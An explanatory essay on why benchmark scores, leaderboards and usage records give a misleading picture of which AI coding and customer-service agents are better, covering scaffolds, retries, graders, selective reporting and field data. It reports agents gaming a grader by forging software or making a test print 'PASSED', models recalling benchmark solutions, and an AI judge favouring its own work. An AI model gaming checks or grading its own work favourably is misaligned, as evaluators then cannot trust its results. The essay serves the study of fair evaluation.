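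The way a test connects to the model can also change the score. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models cut off answers early or returned errors, which lowered scores. According to Epoch, the developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to it.

Two developers may run different numbers of tasks from the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. The 23 tasks OpenAI left out could add between 0 and 4.6 percentage points to GPT-5's score on all 500. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits at the same time, and the same models' scores rose significantly. Its main graph now leaves out the older results.

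### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. One developer could therefore report 30% and another 83% for the same agent, if the first allowed one attempt per task and the second allowed five and counted any success.

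The real increase is usually smaller because, as in METR's repeated runs, an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Suppose it always solves 10% of the tasks, solves another 40% half the time, and never solves the remaining 50%. Its average on one attempt is still 30%, but it solves only

10% + 40% × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 49%

of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. One of their agents, built on DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. The formula row shows what would happen if every task had a 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt.

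| | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 88% | 0.5% |
| Measured | 52.9% | 15.5% |

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found this gap earlier, in *SWE-agent*. GPT-4 solved 17.9% of an easier set of SWE-bench tasks in one attempt and 32.7% in at least one of six, where the formula for independent attempts predicts 69%. Retries can also exceed the formula's prediction if the agent learns why its last attempt failed, but those attempts are no longer independent.

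Counting a task as solved when any attempt succeeds is useful only if someone can recognize the correct answer. Hidden tests do this on a benchmark, but a customer with five proposed repairs has to choose one. In the invented example above, choosing at random gives 30% again, and always choosing a correct repair when there is one gives 49%. Choosing a correct repair in four out of five of those cases gives 39%. A fair score for a system that makes several attempts is therefore the success rate of the one answer it submits, reported with the cost of all the attempts.

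On questions with short answers, a system can submit the answer it reached most often across several attempts. Epoch AI notes that developers could use such majority voting to inflate their scores on GPQA Diamond, although the developers' scores it checked did not differ significantly from its own. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, but can hurt when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

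An agent's score also varies by luck when the whole test is repeated. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times under identical settings, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer could therefore gain a few points by running its test several times and publishing the best result.

### Graders

The grading rule can affect an agent's score as much as the scaffold does. After Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench, the HAL team found that the grader had rejected eight correct answers, some because of tiny rounding differences. When the team accepted those answers and removed one impossible task, the score rose to 95%. The errors had mattered little when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Strong agents solve more of the tasks with faulty grading, so the faults can hide their lead over weaker agents.

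Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. In one task, the hidden test expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't say so. No agent solved it in their first round of tests, but all five systems they tried solved it after they added the missing instruction.

A grader can also pass solutions that should fail. The old version of SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests on the same virtual machine the agent had used, so an agent could pass by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Some agents did forge missing software components. Dan and colleagues now copy each agent's changes to a clean machine before testing them, and the forgeries they found no longer pass.

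Tests also cover only part of what makes a repair good. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review repairs by five AI models, along with the original human repairs. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI repairs that had passed the tests. Maintainers could therefore prefer an agent that writes tidy, readable code even if it scores lower than a rival on the tests.

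### Identical settings or each system at its best

An evaluator can reasonably give every model the same settings. SWE-bench's maintainers do this with mini-SWE-agent, which they do not tune for higher scores. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also tests every model in one scaffold, Terminus-2, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Testing this way shows how much better one model is than another *in that scaffold*. This is useful to a company choosing a model for its own scaffold, if that scaffold resembles the evaluator's.

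It is also reasonable to test each system with the scaffold and effort setting that suit it best. This compares finished products, which is what most customers buy, and gives a better idea of the most a model can do. But the result depends partly on how much work went into each scaffold, and a developer may have tuned its own scaffold on the tasks in the test.

When Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 use the same scaffold on CORE-Bench, the choice of scaffold determines which model scores higher. When each uses its better scaffold, Opus 4.5 leads by 78% to 51%. The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold would work for all models, and began to reconsider after this result. I think they were right to, because a customer who can use Claude Code learns little from Opus 4.5's 42% in a scaffold that doesn't suit it.

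Leaderboards often run some models in their developer's own scaffold and others in a scaffold built by someone else. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude models run in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and xAI's in Grok Build, but Gemini 3.8 Flash runs in mini-SWE-agent and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 runs in Claude Code. Gemini's score of 19.1% might have been higher in a scaffold that Google had tuned for it.

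The same limit can also affect scaffolds differently. When METR (2026) compared scaffolds, it gave each model the same number of tokens in every scaffold. It later warned that the limit might have been too low for Claude Code and Codex, which may use tokens faster than METR's own scaffolds.

An evaluator who tests each system at its best should still use the same grader, internet rules and number of submitted answers for all of them. The evaluator also needs to set a spending limit, because a developer can nearly always raise a system's score with more effort or more attempts.

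### Comparing success and cost

Instead of choosing one limit, an evaluator can plot each system's success rate against its cost. A system is on the *frontier* if no other system does at least as well for less money, or better for the same money. A buyer can ignore the rest, at least for work like the benchmark's. These are five of the results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with the cost of the whole evaluation:

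| System | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | $600 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | $100 |

Sonnet 5.5 has the second-highest score but is not on the frontier, because Opus 5.5 scores higher and costs less. GPT-6.1 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at less than a fifth of the cost. Opus 5.5 scores 6.6 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs nearly eight times as much, so a buyer could run GPT-6.1 Sol seven times for less than one run of Opus 5.5. Whether those seven runs would beat the one depends on how often the extra attempts solve tasks the first attempt failed, and whether the buyer can tell which attempt worked.

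Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ in token use and cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points for the same model, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold. The difference in cost is probably smaller, since providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Liu and Han calculated actual prices for their three scaffolds, and the most expensive cost at most four times as much as the cheapest.

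Plotting scores against cost accounts fairly well for differences in effort and number of attempts, because both affect the cost. It doesn't correct for a faulty grader or a downloaded answer, which can make a system look both better and cheaper. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI has cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since release, which could have put o3 on a frontier it had missed before, with no change to the model. The plotted cost also excludes the time people spend waiting for an agent and checking its work, which may cost a company more than the tokens.

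## Do developers pick and publish the tests that favour them?

Two developers can use the same scaffold, grader and spending limit and still mislead readers, because each decides which tests to run and which results to publish. AI developers are known to try several versions of a model, leave out tasks and report different benchmarks from their rivals, but it is less clear how much this inflates their scores. The effect is usually small where outsiders can estimate it, but the gaps between leading systems are also small.

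### Four kinds of selection

| What the developer does | What an outsider sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a favorable environment | A high score on unfamiliar tasks | The tasks resemble its customers' work |
| Tries many variants | One score, with no count of attempts | Every developer has to choose among candidates |
| Drops tasks | Fewer tasks than the benchmark contains | Some tasks do not run properly |
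| Withholds whole results | A gap in a table, or nothing | The benchmark is faulty or too easy, or the developer never ran it |

*Selective reporting* means seeing the results of tests or runs and then publishing only some of them. It differs from choosing an easy environment in advance. A company that keeps its cars on easy freeways, for example, may still publish every crash. Outsiders can often spot dropped tasks by counting, but they can't count discarded variants or unpublished results unless someone other than the developer kept a record.

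### The best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of an agent and publishes the best score. Each score is the true level plus noise with a standard deviation of σ. A single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5σ above the true level. All ten scores have a 0.933¹⁰ chance of being below that point, or about 50%, so about half the time the best score is at least 1.5σ too high. On average it is 1.54σ too high.

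| Variants tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

The first few attempts raise the best score the most. In the repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified described in the last section, an agent's best run of ten was about 1 to 3 points above its average.

A developer can pick and publish favourable tests without meaning to mislead anyone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) notes that GPT-5 took SWE-bench Verified with a short prompt that stressed checking its solutions, and that the same prompt did not help the older o3. OpenAI evidently compared prompts, as any careful engineer would, but readers do not know how many it tried.

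### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had been testing unreleased variants on the Arena and publishing only the score of the one they chose. From January to March 2025 they counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. With the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic laboratories. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

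LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It adds that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains by testing several variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since more variants must give a larger gain. LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assumed in the variants' scores. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

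A rough calculation supports LMArena on this. The standard error of a model's rating after n votes is about 347 ÷ √n points if its opponents have well-established ratings and it wins about half its contests. For 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would gain 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points. A 14-point advantage means winning 52% of contests instead of 50%.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in the Arena. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so roughly one in four pairs of identical models would differ by more than those 17 points. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1097 and 1059. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the Arena's voters probably preferred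 the higher-rated version.

An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the useful point that picking a better model is different from picking a lucky one. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best of ten will on average overstate its own true rating by

1.54 × σ² ÷ √(τ² + σ²)

With σ = 6 and τ = 8, the best observed rating is about 15 points above the average variant. Nearly 10 of those points are real improvement and 5.5 are luck. The luck fades if the Arena keeps collecting votes. Once there are as many new votes as old ones, half of it remains in the combined rating, and a rating based only on the new votes would have none. Luck in a developer's score on a fixed benchmark stays there unless someone runs the test again.

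According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena now labels a rating "provisional" if the developer had more than ten models in testing at once before release. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, according to the reply to Singh and colleagues.

I think LMArena is right about the size of the statistical bias, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because private tests also give a developer questions from Arena users to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

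The Arena also did not guarantee that the variant with the published rating was the one customers could use. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). If so, each score could be accurate even though no single model achieved all of them.

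### Dropped tasks

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of the 500 tasks. It listed the other 23 by name and explained that their correct solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. Leaving out a task is reasonable if a correct solution fails because of the test machine.

The omission still matters for a close comparison. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks it attempted, so its score on the full set would have been between 71.5% and 76.1%. It would have needed to solve 16 of the missing 23 to stay ahead of Opus 4.1, and at its usual success rate it would have solved 17. GPT-5 may well have been ahead, but the published scores don't establish it.

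Other evaluators dropped tasks too. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models. Epoch also omitted tasks, and it checked the effect using another group's results for GPT-5 mini, which scored 59.9% with those tasks included and 59.8% without them. This suggests that tasks with technical faults are not especially hard, although the 23 that OpenAI omitted could be different. OpenAI published the list, so anyone can score a rival model on the same 477 tasks.

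### Benchmarks that rivals do not report

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 each appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements analyzed. The tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter.

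Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under categories such as reasoning or agent skills.

These figures somewhat understate the overlap. Baack and colleagues examined announcements and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, where developers often report more results. Models also do different things, and a coding test is irrelevant to an image generator. *SLR-Eval* (2026) avoids both problems by looking only at coding results and including the technical documents. Its survey of 39 releases from six developers between October 2025 and October 2026 still found 26 different public coding benchmarks.

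Developers sometimes stop reporting a benchmark for a good reason. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would no longer publish scores on that test. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

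The evidence was specific and applied to OpenAI's own models, though a skeptic could point out that Anthropic held the record at the time, with 80.9%. Later scores also fit the evidence. An agent that failed all 82 of those tasks could score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 5.5 now scores about 93%, so it must have passed dozens of them, by guessing what the faulty tests required or by remembering it. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but Dan and colleagues later had to repair or remove most of its tasks.

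A benchmark can also become too easy to be informative. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which Indian models get their best results. The leading models would very probably do well on both, so a reader who treated the missing scores as failures would wrongly rank the Indian models above them.

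### Tests that developers build themselves

Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to score its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. It is hard to establish whether such tests favor the company that made them, and direct studies seem to be lacking. Several studies in 2026 tested the related question of whether language models do better on tasks written by models from the same company.

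On average, developers' own tests hardly favour them. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents' use of software tools, found that models had a mean advantage of only 0.5 points on tasks written by their own family, but the differences between models were large. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Without its own family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-placed model instead of clearly ahead of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own family's tasks than on the rest. In *BenchBench* (2026), most families had a small advantage on their own questions, but Claude and Qwen3 had a disadvantage.

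*SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules about software versions, found no significant advantage for any model on its own questions, and Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own. With only 60 questions per family, though, the test could easily have missed a 10-point advantage.

Grading may be a more serious problem than writing the tasks. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to agents, two of the three AI judges were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own work by 0.83 points, after adjusting for the quality of the work and each judge's strictness. That is about twice the gap between first and second place. Grok 4.5 overrated its own work by only 0.11 points. Developers sometimes use their own models as graders too. OpenAI used o3-mini to grade GPT-5 on one test of following instructions, after finding that the default grader, also an OpenAI model, made frequent mistakes.

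None of these studies covers a company whose staff choose tasks with its own product in mind. The best evidence on that is a few cases in which a competitor's model beat the company's own on the company's test. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI took its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first and OpenAI's GPT-5 second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also led SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of freelance programming, and PaperBench, its test of reproducing research, when they launched earlier that year.

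OpenAI therefore does publish tests that it loses. These results are stronger evidence for Claude than a win on Anthropic's own test would have been, since any advantage from designing the test should have gone to OpenAI. However, they do not show that Claude's work was better in substance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting may have swayed the human graders, since over 80% of the work consisted of documents such as PDFs and spreadsheets, and Claude did much worse on plain text.

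### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has a much longer record of companies testing their own products against rivals'. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly, 33 of them funded by a drug company. They removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of the sponsored trials and asked two physicians, who did not know the sponsors, which drug each result favoured. The physicians picked the sponsor's drug in 90% of cases. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

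Two of the researchers then read the full reports to look for causes. They found possible bias in the choice of doses, the speed at which doctors raised them, the selection of patients, the statistics and the wording. For example, raising a rival drug's dose too fast can cause side effects that make it look harder to tolerate. A trial can also enroll patients whom the rival drug has already failed to help. Heres and colleagues thought most of the faults were subtle. The AI equivalents would be giving a rival's model a poor scaffold and choosing tasks that it does badly on.

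Companies may also sponsor the trials they have good reason to expect to win, which would produce the same pattern without bias. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same sets of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked 36% more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Recorded differences in trial design and patients explained little of this gap. Unpublished results appeared to explain more, and the gap shrank as journals and regulators began to require companies to register trials in advance.

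Turner and colleagues (2008) could measure withholding directly, because American regulators had records of trials that never reached a journal. For 12 antidepressants, the regulators judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, rather than 51%.

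Published AI scores may be more reliable than this, because outsiders can cheaply repeat a public benchmark on a released model. Epoch AI checked one model from each of the developers on GPQA Diamond, and its results supported the developers' scores. But nobody has a complete record of the tests that AI developers ran but did not publish.

### What silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose every developer knows its score on some test, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing is free and nobody can lie. If buyers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, everyone above 50 gains by publishing. The developers who remain silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

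The argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a developer ran the test. Suppose only half of them did, and the rest would have averaged 50. Out of 200 developers, 100 then have no score to publish, and those with bad scores can hide among them. The process stops at a score of about 41. The 41 developers who scored below that stay silent, with an average of about 20.5, and the average for everyone silent is

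(100 × 50 + 41 × 20.5) ÷ 141 ≈ 41

Silence is then only slightly bad news. If 90% of developers had run the test, the figure would be 24.

It also fails if publishing is costly, if buyers cannot check the claims, or if they do not notice what is missing. People who read an announcement with 15 good scores rarely ask whether another was left out. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people with bad numbers often did not disclose them, and the people guessing those numbers were not suspicious enough.

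A missing score is therefore most suspicious when the developer almost certainly has it. The developer probably does if the test is cheap to run and current, most rivals report it, and the developer reported it for its previous model. A missing score is not very suspicious if the test is obsolete, or if the developer explained, before it had a new model to sell, why it would stop reporting the test. Even a suspicious omission does not mean that the system did badly, because a company that wants to advertise first place has a reason to withhold a good score that came second.

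## What do records of agents at work reveal about which is better?

Real use avoids some of the problems of benchmarks because customers choose the tasks. But customers don't assign tasks to agents at random, and most records measure something other than the quality of the work. Public records of coding agents from 2025 usually put OpenAI's Codex at or near the top and Devin at or near the bottom. The size of the gaps and the order of the agents in between depend on which work the analyst counts.

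### Pull requests on GitHub

Most studies draw on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor (a code editor with its own agent). By early 2026 it had grown to 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories, according to *AIDev* (2026).

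In popular projects, Li and colleagues found acceptance rates of 65% for Codex, 53% for Claude Code, 51% for Cursor, 49% for Devin and 38% for Copilot, compared with 77% for humans. These rates count requests that were still open as not accepted, and about 30% of Copilot's requests were still open, compared with only 3% of Devin's. Among decided requests, Copilot had a higher acceptance rate than Devin, 54% to 50%.

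Later studies used other filters. In the table, the rates for all requests come from counts in Kraishan (2026), *Not All Agents Are Equal*, those for discussed requests from Pinna and colleagues, and those for Python projects from Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*

| Agent | All requests | Closed, with discussion | Closed, Python projects | Python, adjusted for repository |
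|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.9% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

The type of task explains almost none of the gaps between agents when all requests are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) breaks down the same 33,596 requests by task. If Copilot and Devin had handled Codex's mix of tasks, their rates would still have been about 43% and 54%, respectively. Codex led in eight of ten task types. Claude Code and Cursor each led in one of the other two, but with only eight and 16 requests, respectively.

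Filtering for discussion matters much more. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed requests that someone other than the submitter had reviewed or commented on, and only from projects with certain licenses. With these filters, Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 points to 10. The discussion filter removes over 90% of Codex's requests, which fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that 98.2% of them drew no review comments. Within task types, only six of Pinna and colleagues' 64 comparisons between agents passed a strict significance test. The period also matters. Devin's record starts earlier than the others', and over the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, its rate was 68.0%, level with Copilot's.

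Some projects accept nearly every request, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a model that estimates both how readily each project accepts requests and how well each agent does. An agent gets less credit for acceptances in lenient projects. With this adjustment, Claude Code moves ahead of Codex, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18), and Claude Code had only 219 requests.

This adjustment relies on little overlap between the agents' repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that only 8.3% of popular repositories had received requests from two or more of the agents. For the rest, nobody knows how a second agent would have done. The adjustment therefore depends on the assumption that a project's leniency is unrelated to which agent its developers use, which may well be false.

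The order also changes as the data grow. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 71,677 requests up to October 2025 and adds Google's Jules. Codex is still first, at 82.9%, but Cursor drops to fifth of six, at 52.4%. All these figures describe agents running on 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced several times.

### Which attempts become pull requests

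According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign a GitHub issue to Copilot, which opens the pull request itself, while Devin takes tasks through Slack or a web page. Copilot opens the request before finishing the work, so its failures are publicly recorded. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the developer's own account, and the developer can often review the result first and discard it.

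Suppose two agents each write good code for 60 of 100 tasks. The first opens a pull request for every task, and maintainers accept 60%. Users of the second discard 30 of its 40 failures before anyone else sees them, so maintainers accept 60 of 70 pull requests, or 86%. Comparing acceptance rates within task types or repositories would not reveal that the agents are equally good. An analyst would need to know how many tasks users gave each agent, which GitHub does not record.

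Users also decide which agent gets the difficult work. A programmer who saves the hardest bugs for the best agent will make that agent look worse, and a label such as "bug fix" doesn't show how hard each bug was.

### Why acceptance is not quality

The person who submits a pull request is often the one who accepts it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter had merged 78% of accepted agent requests, compared with 58% of accepted human ones. In Russo's data, 58% of accepted agent requests were merged within six minutes. Such quick merges aren't necessarily careless, because the developer may have checked the code before submitting it. But when the submitter also merges the request, acceptance reflects one person's opinion of work they had asked for.

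Projects may since have become stricter about reviewing agents' requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. It averages across projects, so a few very busy ones don't dominate. Acceptance rates from 2025 and 2026 may therefore measure different things.

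Records of what happens to code after it is merged are better evidence. Kraishan followed merged requests for 90 days and found that developers had reverted (undone) 6.1% of Codex's, 11.5% of humans' and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents were not clearly different from humans. So Codex's high acceptance rate probably doesn't come from lax reviewing alone, though developers who merge code unread may also be slow to notice its faults. The measure is rough because it counts commits that are described as reverts and touch the request's most-changed file. It can therefore miss a rewrite that isn't described as a revert, and it may count the undoing of someone else's change.

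Comparing agents by the faults in their merged code is also difficult because their changes differ in size. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that differences between agents in the number of quality issues largely disappeared after dividing by the amount of code changed. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code request changed 495 lines, while the medians for the other agents were between 61 and 96, so counts per request would put Claude Code at a disadvantage. But dividing by size can be too generous to an agent that writes more code than it needs. If an agent writes 500 lines where 50 would do, at the same rate of faults per line, the customer gets more faults for each bug fixed.

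### The same developers with a different model

Comparing the same people before and after they switch models removes many of these differences. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied a switch that software developers had not chosen. On June 12, 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

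Hua tracked 297 Fable 5 users and 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua measured how much this share changed for the Fable 5 users when they lost and regained access, then subtracted the change among the other developers on the same days. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of anything that affected everyone at once.

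Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer model at one of five ordinary upgrades, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). In a similar comparison, developers who upgraded had 2.4% more requests merged per week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%).

Hua concludes that benchmark gains did not really lead to more finished work. The merge rates are weak evidence for this because they had hardly any room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its eventual users were already merging 93% of their requests within a week, and in a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves. The weekly count has no ceiling, but its interval still includes a gain of 10%. Developers with a better model may also take on harder work, which neither measure would show.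 The study's design is much better than its outcome measure, and a repeat that used reverts or independent reviews could provide stronger evidence.

The main comparison does not rank developers either, because both models were Anthropic's. Assigning tasks to agents at random could rank them, but Hua notes that the randomized field experiments so far compare having AI with not having it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compares two kinds of tool, agents and copilots (which suggest code while a person writes), rather than rival agents. No field trial appears to have assigned real tasks at random to competing companies' agents.

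A software company could easily run a randomized trial. It would assign each incoming task to one of the two agents at random, count every assigned task, including those for which the agent submitted nothing, and have the code reviewed by someone who doesn't know which agent wrote it. If one agent succeeds on 75% of tasks and the other on 70%, the company would need about 1,250 tasks per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Fable 5 users each opened about five requests a day, so 50 developers working at that rate would complete 2,500 tasks in ten working days. The trial would take longer if many tasks came from the same few projects, since their results would tend to be similar. The result would apply to that company's work, which is what the company wants to know about.

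### Resolution rates of customer-service agents

Companies that sell customer-service agents publish the share of conversations their agents "resolve". The software company Intercom claims an average resolution rate of 67% for its agent, Fin, across more than 7,000 teams. An earlier case study, Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, gave an average of 51% and a maximum of 86%. One customer's rate can therefore be 35 points above the average for the same product, which is more than enough to hide a difference between two sellers' agents.

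Fin's documentation defines the rate as

conversations Fin resolved ÷ conversations Fin was involved in

Intercom no longer counts a conversation as involving Fin if Fin was active but never had the opportunity to answer. Suppose Fin is active in 800 of 1,000 conversations, cannot answer in 100 of those, and resolves 480. Its resolution rate was 60% under the old definition and is 69% under the new one, although it resolves 48% of all conversations either way. The new definition is sensible for judging the answers Fin gives. But Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics* lists a customer's own escalation rules among the reasons Fin may be unable to answer. A shop could therefore raise its resolution rate by sending every refund dispute straight to a human, because those disputes would drop out of the calculation. Intercom lets customers switch back to the old definition during the transition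 to compare the two.

"Resolved" is harder to define. In a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer complained that Intercom assumes Fin has solved a problem when it has not. Fin had taken part in 40 conversations and Intercom counted 16 as resolved, but the customer judged that nine of those were not, which lowers the rate from 40% to 17.5%. (The post says 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Sixteen conversations from one unhappy customer are too few to correct the average, but sellers do have to choose what counts as resolved. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 confirm that the agent helped, 35 leave without saying anything and 35 ask for a human. A seller can report 65% if it counts silence as success, but only 30% if it requires confirmation.

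Even when sellers use the same definition, one with simpler queries can look better. If most of its conversations are about deliveries and most of a rival's are billing disputes, it can report the higher rate even though its agent is worse at both. Separate rates for each type of query would expose this. Random assignment is easier here than in programming, because a business with thousands of similar conversations can randomly assign each new one to either agent, then check how many people in each group come back with the same problem.

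### Counts of published incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A rival that had published two would not necessarily have better-behaved agents. As with crash counts that lack mileage, the number depends on how much people use the agents, and also on how well the developer looks:

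published cases = tasks × misbehavior per task × share noticed × share published

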